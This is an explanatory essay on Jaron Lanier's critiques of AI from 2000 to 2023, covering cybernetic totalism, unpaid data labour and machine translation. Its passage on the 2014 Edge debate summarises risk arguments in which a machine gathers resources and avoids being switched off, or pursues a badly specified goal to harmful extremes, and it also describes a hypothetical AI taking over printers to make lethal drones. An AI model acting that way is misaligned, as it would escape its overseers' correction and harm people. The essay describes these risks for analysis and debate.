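# Jaron Lanier's arguments against AI as a being, 2000 to 2023, and how consistent they were

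## What did Lanier argue about AI in 2000?

Jaron Lanier (born 1960) is an American computer scientist, musician and author, best known for early work on virtual reality, which surrounds a user with a computer-generated space. In the mid-1980s he co-founded VPL Research, the first company to sell virtual reality goggles and gloves, and colleagues credit him with the term "virtual reality". By 2000 he was lead scientist of the National Tele-Immersion Initiative, a group of research universities trying to let people in distant places meet in a shared three-dimensional scene. He joined Microsoft in 2006 and has worked in its research division since 2009, but he does not speak for the company on AI.

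For more than two decades, Lanier has argued that artificial intelligence is a belief people hold about software, not a new kind of being. He held this view before he wrote the essay that made it known. *Agents of Alienation*, from around the mid-1990s, attacked "intelligent agents", programs that were supposed to learn a user's tastes and pick out matching news or music. Lanier thought an agent differed from an ordinary filter only in how the user thought of it. He argued that users defer to the program because it is supposed to be smart, start to think of it as a person, and end up limiting themselves to the categories it can represent. He wrote that if users could open and edit the profile the program kept of them, there would be no agent left.

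Lanier gave a fuller statement in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), published that September on Edge, a website where scientists and technologists publish essays and answer one another. *Wired* magazine ran it that December as "One-Half of a Manifesto". The *Wired* subtitle, preserved in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008), was about stupid software saving the future from "neo-Darwinian machines". The missing half would have praised the digital culture Lanier liked. He insisted that he was happier than ever to be working with computers.

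### The six beliefs

Lanier's target was what he called cybernetic totalism, the belief that information processing is the best and complete account of reality, people included. The word "cybernetic" goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who compared steering a ship with the feedback in a device such as a thermostat. Lanier admired the metaphor and objected to treating it as the only one. He broke the creed into six beliefs and, for most of them, named believers:

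1. Patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality. Lanier traced this to the first generation of computer scientists: Wiener, Claude Shannon and Alan Turing.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns. Lanier recalled the philosopher Daniel Dennett telling him in debate that humans were simply specialized computers.
3. Subjective experience does not exist, or is a side effect of no importance. Dennett was again the opponent Lanier had in mind.
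4. Darwin's account of biology, or something like it, is the one superior description of all creativity and culture. Lanier thought Dennett and the biologist Richard Dawkins had put the general outlook most sharply, and that the writers Kevin Kelly and Robert Wright had given it its most dramatic versions.
5. Moore's law, the doubling of computing power for a given cost every year and a half or so, will improve the quality of information systems as well as their quantity. Lanier blamed researchers in general for this one.
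6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will overtake people at some moment, perhaps around 2020, after which human life becomes impossible or unrecognizable. Here Lanier named the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had recently accepted much the same forecast and written about it with dread.

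Lanier knew that these people did not all agree with one another. He wondered in print whether Dawkins and Dennett accepted the sixth belief, which he thought followed from the other five. According to Du Pasquier (2002), in *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*, Dennett objected to one part of it, answering on Edge that hoping for bodily immortality any time soon was a technocratic fantasy that underestimated the complexity of life.

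Lanier suspected that any flaw in the step from the first five beliefs to the sixth came from confusing the ideal computers of theory with the real ones on people's desks. He asked readers to judge that technical point separately from his views on the first five beliefs, which he admitted were provocative. The request is sensible, because someone could reject everything he wrote about experience and still agree that software is bad, or the other way round.

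### The Turing test in reverse

Turing had proposed judging a machine by whether a person can tell its conversation from a human's. Lanier took this to mean that a machine which passed would deserve the moral and intellectual standing of a person, which is more than Turing's 1950 paper claims. But his objection doesn't depend on that reading. The test compares a computer with a human, so a pass could mean that the computer has become more like a human or, Lanier wrote, that the human has become less intelligent and less human-like. He had already described this as a measurement problem in *Agents of Alienation*, arguing that because the human is the most flexible element in the experiment, we can't tell whether the change was in the machine.

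Lanier's main example was the credit rating. A lender's program gives higher scores to people with a history of borrowing, so someone who doesn't need a loan takes one out anyway. The score rises and the program appears to have recognized a prudent customer, but the customer has only learned what raises the score and done something slightly foolish to raise it. Lanier concluded that people make themselves stupid to make the software seem smart, and that such miniature Turing tests take place every day.

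He added that people kept trusting the ratings through an epidemic of personal bankruptcies, at a time of low unemployment. A few years later, in an interview with The Sun Magazine, he conceded that ratings predict outcomes to some degree, but said that bankruptcies had risen along with reliance on them. The bankruptcies are weak evidence for his case, because a credit score ranks borrowers against one another, and it can rank them quite well while lenders, reassured by the ranking, lend to more people who will go bankrupt. The evidence about behavior is better, because people rearrange their finances for a credit-scoring program even though nobody mistakes it for a person.

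Lanier also gave a more minor example from word processing. *Artificial Stupidity*, Cave's interview about the essay, describes him trying to abbreviate "tele-immersion" as "tele-i" while Microsoft Word kept capitalizing the "i". Lanier thought programmers tolerated features like this, and imposed them on others, because they saw them as early steps toward a thinking machine. He argued that disbelief in AI has a practical benefit, because people who do not believe in it will demand better software. This is what he meant when he wrote that AI is "better understood as a belief system instead of a technology".

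If a machine passes the test, that result alone does not show whether the machine became more intelligent or the judges became less so, so a careful experimenter would have to test the judges too. The argument does not rule out machines becoming more intelligent.

### The circle of empathy

Lanier treated whether a computer could ever deserve moral concern as a separate question that no test could decide. He asked readers to imagine that each person draws a circle around themselves, with whatever they think deserves empathy, respect and rights inside it and whatever they consider less important or less alive outside. He called this the circle of empathy, and said that many of his colleagues wanted computers inside it, now or eventually.

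Lanier's argument starts from his debates with Dennett. Dennett's side held that experience is an illusion that arises because one part of a machine has to model the rest. Lanier replied that an illusion is itself an experience, so experience is the one thing nobody can explain away as an illusion. But only the person having an experience can observe it, so nobody can prove or disprove that a computer has any. He compared attempts to prove that a computer could be sentient to the old proofs of God's existence. He predicted that a new Kant would eventually write a book showing that such attempts about computers were futile, and proposed to proceed as if that book already existed. He argued that everyone has to draw a circle of empathy somewhere, and that where they draw it is ultimately a matter of faith. Lanier left computers outside his for pragmatic, aesthetic and political reasons, but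 said the decision finally rested on his own faith.

Lanier told The Sun Magazine that he settled such questions for animals by spending time around a species and seeing how he felt, and that he had stopped eating squid. He also wanted a "demilitarized zone" at the circle's edge for disputed cases, and said he could put computers there out of respect for colleagues who felt strongly. But he answered "an emphatic no" to giving computers full membership. His reasons were partly political. He argued that computer scientists design the tools everyone else uses to communicate, so their private view of what a person is gets built into other people's lives.

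Critics objected to the word "faith". Rodney Brooks, then director of the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, urged Lanier to give up the idea "that we are different from machines in some fundamental, ineffable way" (quoted by Cave). Brooks also called Lanier "a closet Searlean", after John Searle, the philosopher who argued that running a program can never be enough for understanding. Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, took up the phrase and asked whether Lanier would put neurons inside the circle. Researchers had already emulated single neurons, and substantial clusters of them, in detail. Lanier would have to draw a line somewhere between one emulated neuron and a whole emulated brain, and Kurzweil could not see where. He wrote that Lanier, like Searle, "just assumes his conclusion".

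That is true, but Lanier had already said so. The neuron question is harder to dismiss, because even someone who draws a line on faith has to say where it falls. Lanier knew the argument, since he describes a version of it in *Mindless Thought Experiments*, in which silicon substitutes replace a person's neurons one at a time, and calls it an old chestnut. The manifesto only hints at a principled answer, in an undeveloped remark that Martians might not be able to tell a Macintosh from a space heater. The idea is that a machine counts as a computer only within a culture that uses it as one. If so, computation depends on an observer in a way that pain does not, and copying a neuron's computation need not copy whatever matters about it.

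Kurzweil's view of consciousness was closer to Lanier's than the label "totalist" suggests. He agreed that no instrument could detect subjective experience without philosophical assumptions built into it, and that consciousness was the most important ontological question.

### Why faster hardware did not mean better software

Lanier accepted Moore's law for hardware but said that software had not kept up, which he called the "Great Shame of computer science." He offered several explanations for the lag.

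One was brittleness, the tendency of conventional software to fail completely when conditions change slightly. One wrong character can stop a program from running, whereas one loose bolt makes a bridge only slightly worse. Programmers therefore build around old code instead of changing it, and as a program grows, they spend more effort on small incompatibilities between parts written at different times for different purposes.

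Lanier also argued that for many tasks, the work grows faster than the data. If it grows with the square of the data, for example, twice as many records mean four times the work, so a processor that is twice as fast will take twice as long as the old one did. Because users tend to fill whatever storage they have, their tasks can take longer even as their machines improve.

To illustrate his point for non-technical readers, Lanier described a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them by content. Around 1990, the indexing took about an hour. In 2000, he had to leave it running overnight on a much faster laptop with far more capacity, though the new index also covered much more material. He attributed the delay to disks having grown faster than the speed of the connections to them, which left data queuing like cars at a badly designed junction. The example therefore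 illustrates uneven hardware growth better than it illustrates computationally demanding algorithms.

Lanier considered whether a neural network could solve the problem by growing so large and fast that it had a moment of insight and rewrote its own operating system. He answered that in every known example, a layer that can change quickly cannot change very much. Germs, he noted, adapt quickly to a new drug but would take ages to evolve into owls. Researchers had also spent over a decade trying to evolve software by Darwinian methods, with some impressive isolated results but no improvement to software in general. He concluded that computers would not become virtuoso engineers if the past half century of software was a guide to the next. Later software has challenged this forecast more than any other part of the manifesto. Lanier also had personal experience of the problem. He told Cave that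 in his twenties he had believed he could cure brittleness, had spent a lot of time trying, and "ultimately didn't pull it off".

George Dyson, a historian of technology, accepted Lanier's premise about bad code on Edge but drew the opposite conclusion. In a passage excerpted in McCarty's *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices* (2000), Dyson recalled John von Neumann's work on building reliable organisms out of unreliable components. He argued that lousy code on good hardware amounts to the same thing as good code on lousy hardware. In his view, bad code would push computing toward the error-tolerant methods of molecular biology, and so bring "the digital universe to life". Dyson offers an analogy without a mechanism, but it exposes a gap in Lanier's reasoning, which treats bad code only as something that slows progress.

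### Helpdesks and immortals

Lanier argued that if hardware kept improving while software stayed mediocre, maintaining computers would eventually occupy almost everyone. Only half joking, he called the result "a planet of helpdesks" and said it would achieve the socialist dream of full employment by capitalist means. In the same spirit, he imagined a Windows crash saving humanity from a race of superintelligent robots.

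Lanier was most afraid of the gap between the ultra-rich and everyone else, whereas Joy feared self-replicating machines and a lone madman with an engineered epidemic. Efficient markets already let people make in months a fortune that used to take decades, and those people were living as long as ever, or longer. If biotechnology made near-immortality possible, managing a living body in that much detail would depend on software, and bad software would keep the treatment so expensive that only the richest could buy it. Lanier asked whether they and the rest would still be recognizable as one species by the middle of the century. He found it ironic that the same bad software that protected humanity from cheap biological weapons and runaway machines would also reserve long life for the few. He proposed no economic remedy in 2000, and the idea of paying people for their data came later.

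Lanier wrote that whatever happened would be "the responsibility of individual people who do specific things". He also wrote that "There is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility." On this view, people who call a system autonomous stop asking who built it, switched it on and chose to obey it. The belief is also self-fulfilling, because people who think a machine is in charge stop supervising it. Lanier told Cave that programmers needed something like a Hippocratic oath that put the present user ahead of the future of autonomous computers.

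This claim depends on software being bad if it is about control, but not if it is about blame, because even a brilliant machine has makers. Lanier listed the likely outcomes of a world full of tiny robots. They might run old software, evolve as slowly as nature does and so do little for millions of years, or do new things soon while depending on humans. He wrote that people stay in control in every case. But he left out machines that do new things without depending on humans, and the only reason he gave was his low opinion of software.

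### Dennett and the argument on Edge

Dennett responded, "Grow up and do some real criticism, worth responding to," in a line Du Pasquier quotes. In a longer passage in McCarty, he compared the manifesto with *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the 1976 book by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. He found that both wavered between saying the totalists' dream is impossible and saying people must refuse to follow them because they might succeed. He suggested a charitable way to reconcile the two claims, which is that the totalists are wrong, but taking them seriously will produce something evil that is different from what they dream of. This fairly summarizes the credit-rating argument. Dennett also warned Lanier that the essay would make him the darling of readers who hated technology and understood none of it.

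Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, replied that almost anything yields new insights when someone imagines it as computer code. Lanier had granted this, but complained that his friends confused "the viability of a perspective with its triumphant superiority". Harvey Blume thought, in *The American Prospect*, that respondents in general had argued over practical matters and overlooked the objection to totalism as such. Lanier was partly to blame, because he had raised so many practical matters himself.

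### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil gave the most thorough answer. He and Lanier had spoken one after the other at an event in Atlanta in the autumn of 2000, where Kurzweil showed many slides of exponential curves. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether Kurzweil was picking points to fit the curves he wanted. He wrote that a pessimist could cite Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the recent failed Mars missions to "prove" that space exploration was winding down. He added that dinosaurs had also been getting bigger at one time but never reached the moon.

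Kurzweil replied in July 2001 that adding more data only made the trends clearer. He wrote that any single technology levels off, but people then move to another, as they had from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and the successive curves combine into one that keeps rising. He said Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", the shortsightedness of someone absorbed in current difficulties. As an example, he cited biochemists in 1985, who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome. Many of them scoffed at a plan to finish in fifteen years.

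Kurzweil cited figures on the progress of software. A speech recognition program with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000 in 1985, while a far more accurate one with a 100,000-word vocabulary cost $50 in 2001. He said teams of three or four now did in a few months what had taken a dozen people a year or more 25 years earlier. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled roughly every year. He invited anyone who thought old computers were more responsive to go back to using one. He also argued that complex software need not be brittle, since programs were already landing airplanes and monitoring patients in critical care.

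The airplanes are a weaker example than they look, because Lanier had said that software could not be both reliable and easy to modify, except approximately and at great expense, and landing systems are expensive and seldom modified. Kurzweil also agreed that software lagged badly, but denied that it mattered. By his figures, hardware doubles every year and software productivity every six years, so over twenty years hardware improves about a millionfold and software productivity about tenfold.

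The best part of Kurzweil's reply is his argument that nobody would have to write intelligence out line by line. Researchers could work out the brain's methods region by region and copy them, and he expected detailed models of the whole brain within thirty years. Lloyd Watts had already modeled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing, and speech software built on those models could pick one speaker out of background noise. Engineers could also use self-organizing methods, such as neural networks, whose behavior their designers do not specify in advance. These methods let a system become more complex without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic. Kurzweil pointed out that the useful information in the human genome comes to about 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word, yet it gives rise to a brain with 100 trillion connections because the genome specifies a process that organizes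 itself. Lanier had described neural networks as one more program on top of a bad operating system, and the manifesto does not address the possibility that they might avoid brittleness altogether.

Kurzweil also corrected the dates, saying he expected $1,000 of hardware to match the brain by 2020, the software to follow around 2030, and machine intelligence to dominate perhaps in 2040 or 2050. He doubted that the rich would keep the benefits to themselves, since information technologies quickly become almost free. He agreed that human destiny was in human hands, but he included technology in "human hands".

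Lanier called the whole enterprise of AI an intellectual mistake. Kurzweil replied that skeptics could always say so. Each time a machine achieves one of the field's goals, he argued, people stop calling it AI and treat it as just a useful technique, so the name covers only what machines cannot yet do.

Lanier came closest to answering Kurzweil in an interview with The Sun Magazine when he was forty-four, though he was not addressing him. Like Kurzweil, he thought that people redefine an achievement once a machine has matched it. But while Kurzweil accused skeptics of playing down the machine's achievement, Lanier thought enthusiasts were leaving out part of what people do. He said that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chess had to be redefined as only the moves, without the mind games and silent communication of a championship match. Chess is an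 awkward example for him, because its rules have always decided the game on the moves alone. His point is stronger for activities such as conversation, where no rules settle in advance what counts as doing it well.

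## How did the argument turn to unpaid human work between 2006 and 2014?

In 2000 Lanier mostly complained about bad software and the people who lowered themselves to suit it. By 2014 he was making the more serious charge that companies present a program as intelligent to avoid paying the people whose work makes it run. The change began with an essay about Wikipedia.

### From Wikipedia to siren servers

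*Digital Maoism* (Lanier, 2006) starts from a small grievance. Lanier's Wikipedia entry called him a film director because he had made one experimental short, which he hoped nobody would see again. Whenever someone corrected the entry, an anonymous editor changed it back within a day. He didn't mind Wikipedia as an experiment, but he objected to the growing habit of treating text with no visible author as the voice of a wise collective, and to the race among websites to become the one that aggregated all the others. Kevin Kelly had recommended popurls, which aggregated sites that themselves collected whatever their users voted for. When Lanier looked at it on May 27, 2006, he found a student's record for eating ice cream but no mention of a new approach to diabetes that might prevent nerve damage.

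Lanier drew the parallel with AI himself. He argued that people expect a new kind of mind to appear, then lower their standards until it seems to have appeared. If they come to believe that the internet is an entity with something to say, they devalue the people who wrote what is on it. He discussed money only briefly, observing that Google News had better funding and a safer future than most of the reporters whose stories it displayed: "The aggregator is richer than the aggregated." He called the search for new ways to pay writers a profound and difficult topic but did not pursue it.

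Many of those who replied thought Lanier had grouped together systems that had little in common, such as Wikipedia and the television contest *American Idol*. The New York Times summarized their objection in its review of the year's ideas, which Edge reprinted as *The 6th Annual Year in Ideas*. The review added that many Wikipedia articles have only a few writers and editors. This weakens the idea of a hive mind but supports Lanier's later argument, because if a few particular people did the work, they could be paid for it.

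In his first book, *You Are Not a Gadget*, Lanier (2010) returned to cybernetic totalism and spelled out an idea the manifesto had only hinted at. He wrote that a computer "isn't even there unless a person experiences it". Without someone from the right culture to interpret the bits, he argued, there is only a warm mass of patterned silicon. A real bullet kills people whatever they believe, but a virtual bullet doesn't exist until somebody recognizes it as a picture of a bullet. This is a reasonable argument about meaning, but it doesn't show that computers are harmless, since patterned silicon connected to a real gun can fire it with nobody there to interpret anything.

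The book also developed the comparison with religion. Lanier likened the Singularity, the idea that machines will design better machines at a growing pace until they suddenly rule the Earth, to the Rapture, the belief among American evangelicals that God will call the virtuous to heaven just before hell breaks out on Earth. He grew up in rural New Mexico, where gas stations had paintings of the Rapture that showed cars crashing after their drivers had vanished. Someone who expects either event soon has less reason to fix present problems. Lanier granted that something like the Singularity might be true over thousands or millions of years, so he objected largely to the timing.

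In the second part of the book, Lanier (2010) added an economic failure of cybernetic totalism to the spiritual and behavioral ones. He said free copying was already ruining musicians and newspaper reporters and would ruin filmmakers next. To connect this to his older argument, he took up the slogan "information wants to be free" and replied that information wants nothing. It is only "alienated experience", which one person stored and another has to experience before it means anything. People who talk about information as if it were alive forget the people who made it, and then see no reason to pay them.

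Ben Ehrenreich reviewed the book in *Jaron Lanier* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) and thought Lanier was blaming the wrong people. Lanier blamed the commercialization of the web on the decisions of programmers who did not value human expression, and he politely resisted Ehrenreich's attempts to get him to criticize the market. Ehrenreich pointed out that capitalism tends to turn everything into a commodity, whatever programmers believe.

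Lanier's next book, *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), was about markets, though he proposed more markets as the remedy. Its central idea is the siren server, his term for a powerful computer network that gathers people's data without paying them and concentrates the profit. George Dyson introduced an extract from the book, and Dyson and Lanier's *Share the Digital Wealth* names Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Google as the four leading siren servers. In 2000 Lanier had joked that bad software would keep everyone employed, but now he saw people ending up in either dead-end or elite jobs, with less and less in between.

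As a remedy, Lanier proposed that every time a network uses something a person did, it should record who that person was and pay them, even if the sum is tiny. He borrowed the computing pioneer Ted Nelson's idea of two-way links, so that a copy always points back to its source. Lanier imagined a home robot sewing a dress from a design it found online. The designer would earn something from each dress, and a person who wore it well might make a little money by popularizing it. He told Nieman Lab, in *Jaron Lanier wants to build a new middle class on micropayments* (2013), that this would be a freelance economy in which people earned wealth as well as income.

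### "The Myth of AI"

In November 2014, Lanier visited John Brockman, the editor of Edge, and talked for an hour. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had recently warned that AI might destroy humanity, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had just published *Superintelligence*, a book about what happens if machines surpass people. Edge published the talk as *The Myth of AI* (Lanier, 2014), which combined his older complaints with his newer one about money.

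Lanier suggested that AI would probably be less of a threat "if AI was a real thing" than it is "as a fake thing". By "fake" he meant the story that AI techniques all lead to a new form of life that will be superior to people, not that the programs fail to work. He loved the field, and had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its work on recognizing patterns such as faces. He said it would be ridiculous to tell anyone not to study deep learning, the many-layered neural networks that were then starting to produce the field's best results. According to the blog Utopia or Dystopia, he had also told a journalist that humanlike machines were likely by around 2100.

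Lanier described several harms that come from believing the story of a superhuman machine, but he did not estimate how dangerous a real one would be, so he had no basis for saying which was more dangerous. He did show that the belief can do damage even if no such machine is ever built.

The mildest harm was the "AI winter", in which researchers promise too much, investors lose patience and careers collapse. Lanier admitted that everyone in the field already complained about this.

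His point about recommendation systems was less familiar, and it extends the credit-rating example of 2000. A company bases its recommendations on what other people chose, but those people were choosing from earlier recommendations. Lanier argued that after a while nobody can tell whether the system is measuring taste or which manipulations work. To find out, the company would need to observe people who had never been influenced by its recommendations. It can get a partial answer by switching off recommendations for a random group of users and comparing their choices with everyone else's. That would show how the system affects people this month, but not how years of using it have changed everyone's taste.

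### The translators behind the program

Lanier thought automatic translation was the easiest way to see how a mistaken belief about machines turns into an economic problem.

1. For about three decades, researchers looked for a small, elegant program that could take dictionaries for two languages and translate between them. The linguist Noam Chomsky's work had suggested that language might have a compact core. Lanier called this a perfectly reasonable hypothesis, which failed because nobody could make it work.
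2. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere tried something else. They collected a huge number of documents that people had already translated, and had a program match phrases in a new document with phrases in the old ones and combine the results. The output was neither artful nor always correct, but people could use it.
3. The program needs new examples all the time, because slang, news and references change every day. Companies therefore gather fresh translations daily from, in Lanier's estimate, millions of translators who don't know about it.
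4. Nobody pays them for this. Companies present the service as a freestanding intelligence, often with a name and a face, and the illusion depends on ignoring where the examples came from.

Lanier argued that translators are the opposite of buggy whips, the usual example given in answer to complaints about lost jobs. Nobody needed buggy whips once cars had replaced carriages, but machine translation still depends on translators' work, even though they are no longer paid for it.

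This argument differs from the one about software quality. In 2000 Lanier could say that a program only seemed smart because its users had lowered themselves to its level. But machine translation was useful, and he called it a great thing, so he now attributed the missing intelligence to the people who had supplied the examples instead of the person using the program. Building a better program became a much harder way to refute him, because if it needs more examples, it depends more on the people who made them.

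The same step let Lanier use the religious comparison to make an economic argument. He argued that in many religions people had given up power and labor to serve a deity, and the priests had benefited. He compared translators to workers who are told they are building a pyramid for a god when they are really building it for an elite. He said the new elite could claim that the translators were helping the AI and not the owners of the computers. Lanier did not think the believers were wicked. He said he liked most of the people who had done well out of cloud computing, and that he was probably one of them.

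The comparison explains how a belief could make it easier not to pay people, but the belief may not be necessary. Musicians and photographers, both of whom Lanier named, were also losing income, and that didn't require anyone to think of a file-sharing service as a person. Ehrenreich's point about the market applies here too, because a company that can get translations for free will take them regardless of what its engineers think about the Singularity.

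### What happened to translators

In 2014 Lanier said translators were seeing a severe decline in their pay and prospects. The best test of this is a 2025 study by two Oxford researchers, Llanos-Paredes and Frey, who compared 695 local labor markets in the United States. People took up Google Translate faster in some markets than in others after it became a phone app in 2010, and fewer translators had jobs where people used it more.

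That pattern could be misleading if translators in the places that took up the app were already struggling for some other reason. The paper therefore uses an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the use of Google Translate but should have no other connection to translators' jobs. It also uses placebo tests, which look for the effect where it should be absent. Both checks supported the result.

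Frey puts the total at about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than there would have been without widespread machine translation. This is a shortfall in growth, not a count of people who lost their jobs. From 2012 to 2021, the American translation industry's revenue rose from $33.5 billion to $37 billion. That is only about 10 percent in nine years, too little to call a boom that left workers out, and prices rose faster unless the figures already allow for inflation.

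The decline has since become steeper. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, from 2026, reports that translators' share of American employment is down almost 20 percent from its peak, with most of the drop in the last five years. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of freelancers around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, in which translators completed fewer tasks and earned less, while web developers did more work and earned more. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) finds that the cheaper end of the translation market is under threat, while clients at the top still need very good translators.

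Lanier was right that machine translation would hurt translators, but someone who thought translators were obsolete, like buggy whips, would have predicted the same thing. The new part of his claim was that the machines still depend on the people they displace, and the employment figures can't show whether that is true.

The evidence on that question is more mixed. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) argues that translators have been teaching AI for a long time. Researchers developed and tested the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, on machine translation. But the paper also says it would be wrong to claim that language models came from translation data alone. The working conditions that *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* describes come closest to Lanier's picture. Online platforms hire translators to correct a machine's draft, often for poor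 pay, and collect more and more data from them as they work to automate the job further. However, these translators know whom they are working for and are paid for their corrections, whereas the millions of people Lanier described got nothing.

### Who would pay, and how much?

Lanier thought investors contradicted themselves. They would value a company at tens of billions of dollars because it held data about ordinary people, then say that those people, the only source of the data, had nothing valuable to offer.

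The strongest objection to paying people for their data is that each person's contribution can be worth very little alone, even though the contributions must be worth something together. Suppose a translation service earns $100 million a year from the work of two million translators and gives them half. Each translator gets $25. The market price might be even lower, because the service would hardly get worse if any one translator withdrew, so no single translator could ask for more. If they all withdrew together, the service would be in serious trouble, and they could demand substantial payment. But they would then be paid because they had organized, not because record-keeping had improved.

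Lanier could answer that the payments would come from many services and continue for years, as royalties do. That would help people whose work is used heavily, but it would do less for the large middle class he wanted to rebuild, unless the payments were far larger than in this example.

He spent longer on another objection, that people are already paid in free services. Lanier called these informal benefits and said a civilization needs formal ones. A musician who lives from gig to gig earns nothing on the day a child is sick, which is why people invented savings, employment and property. He saw such formal benefits as the difference between a slum and a city. This is a good argument that free email does not replace an income, but it doesn't show that the income has to come from data, since a government could tax the siren servers and pay for sick leave.

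### Killer drones

Later in the talk, Lanier turned to the fear that had prompted it. He asked his audience to imagine that someone finds a cheap way to 3-D print a small drone that can fly up to a person and kill them. In one version, disaffected teenagers or terrorists make so many of these drones that nobody can find and stop them all. In the other, an AI takes over 3-D printers and does the same thing. Lanier asked whether it mattered which version happened.

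Lanier thought the algorithm made almost no difference to the harm. The harm comes from the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world, here the drone. A random process that released enough drones would be as bad. So a society that worries about the algorithm is avoiding a harder political problem, how to stop people from making and using such devices. Lanier said nobody in the technology business wanted to face that problem because the answer would involve some kind of social structure that "isn't perfect anarchy".

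The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, replied within days. In a note to *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*, the institute compared Lanier's claim to saying that humans control the Earth because of their actuators, the parts that act on the world, rather than their intelligence. Many animals are stronger than people or have sharper teeth, but people dominate them by planning, cooperating and making new tools when the old ones fail.

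That reply is a good objection to the thought experiment, because Lanier stipulated that the AI does exactly what the teenagers do. If two attackers behave identically, it doesn't matter which one is attacking, but the fear was about an attacker that behaves differently. If the police seize the drones and lock up the printers, most teenagers will give up, but a very capable planner would look for some other way to do harm. Controlling actuators would then mean controlling all of them, including the ones nobody has thought of. Lanier's advice is still sound for drones, since a rule that keeps them scarce protects people from both kinds of attacker.

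MIRI aimed most of its article at other contributors to the Edge discussion. The psychologist Steven Pinker had asked why an intelligent machine would want to take over the world, which he thought was a human male preoccupation. MIRI answered that almost any goal gives a machine some reason to gather resources and remove threats, even if it doesn't seek power for its own sake. A machine whose only goal was to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, for example, would do better with more computers, and better still if nobody could switch it off.

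Lanier and MIRI were closer on timing than their tone suggests. Lanier had said that accelerating toward a goal means nothing if you don't know how far away it is. MIRI agreed that exponential curves were a poor guide. It cited a survey in which the most-cited AI scientists gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI, and said that its own author and Bostrom leaned toward later dates. But it thought people should start working on safety early because the problem might take decades to solve.

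Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, replied on Edge after most of the others. He recalled that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction the next day. In March 1939 Szilard demonstrated uranium fission and went home almost certain that the world was headed for grief. Russell meant the story as a warning about confident statements that something cannot be done, not as proof that AI is dangerous.

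Russell mainly argued that the danger lies in machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of badly chosen goals. Suppose a machine can change *n* features of the world, but its instructions mention only *k* of them. If it pushes hard on those *k*, it will often set the others to extreme values, because its instructions don't rule that out. If people care about one of the others, they may get a terrible result from a machine that did precisely what they asked, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Russell wanted researchers to change the field's aim from intelligence as such to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values.

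Russell's argument doesn't require the machine to be alive, conscious or a person. Someone could accept everything Lanier said about the mythology of AI and about unpaid translators, and still think Russell was right to worry. Russell also mentioned that such a machine might be connected to the internet, billions of screens and most of our infrastructure. It would then not need to print drones, because people would already have given it actuators.

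Lanier said that "for the time being" there was no AI algorithm good enough to run the drones, so his lack of concern was a judgment about the technology of 2014. He put no such time limit on his argument about the translators.

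## What did Lanier say once large language models arrived?

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and converse. OpenAI made such programs famous when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Lanier already had an explanation for them, because he had argued since 2006 that people mistake the combined work of many others for a new kind of mind.

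### The 2020 essay with Glen Weyl

*AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*, which Lanier wrote for WIRED in 2020 with Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft, argues that "AI" names a set of beliefs about what computers are for, not a particular kind of program. Lanier and Weyl were answering a common worry about China. Many people expected China to overtake the West because its government faced fewer limits on collecting data and could direct resources centrally. They thought whichever power reached superhuman intelligence first would probably dominate, and privacy had started to look like a luxury in the West. This worry treats AI as a single thing that countries race to build using people's data.

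Weyl developed the idea with other co-authors, including Siddarth and Acemoglu, in *How AI Fails Us* (2021). They argued that the dominant vision of AI treats intelligence as autonomous when it is social. They thought this vision led engineers to try to imitate people instead of helping them, and that it concentrated power in an engineering elite. Calling AI an ideology does not explain what the programs are, and Lanier concentrated on that question in 2023.

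### "Oy, A.I.", January 2023

Lanier wrote *Oy, A.I.* for Tablet, a Jewish magazine, two months after ChatGPT came out. He said in the first sentence that it was a Jewish take on AI, to confuse the bots that people were asking to copy his style, including bots he worked on himself. Lanier (2023) then said that "there is no AI", only a new kind of social collaboration in which programs use massive statistical tables to mash up people's writing and art.

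As in 2014, Lanier accepted that the programs worked, and he expected them to be useful. He complained that newspapers wrote constantly about ChatGPT but hardly ever about what it was good for. He wrote that similar programs had been available before, and that this one caused a sensation because a chat is more theatrical. OpenAI had indeed been selling access to closely related models for months. But the chat format also made the same model more useful, because people could ask in ordinary words and then correct the answer.

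Most of the essay is about worship. Lanier argued that the Israelites went wrong by worshipping the golden calf, not by making it. His list of modern calves includes Adam Smith's invisible hand, corporations that the law treats as persons, the Chinese Communist Party, Wikipedia and the latest AI programs. In each case, he wrote, a lot of people disappear into an imaginary superhero. During 2022 he had tried to talk people without much money out of buying NFTs, digital collectibles that many owners expected to resell at a profit, and they had looked at him with pity. He saw the same look on technology billionaires who expected to live forever, or who thought a smart enough AI would fix the climate.

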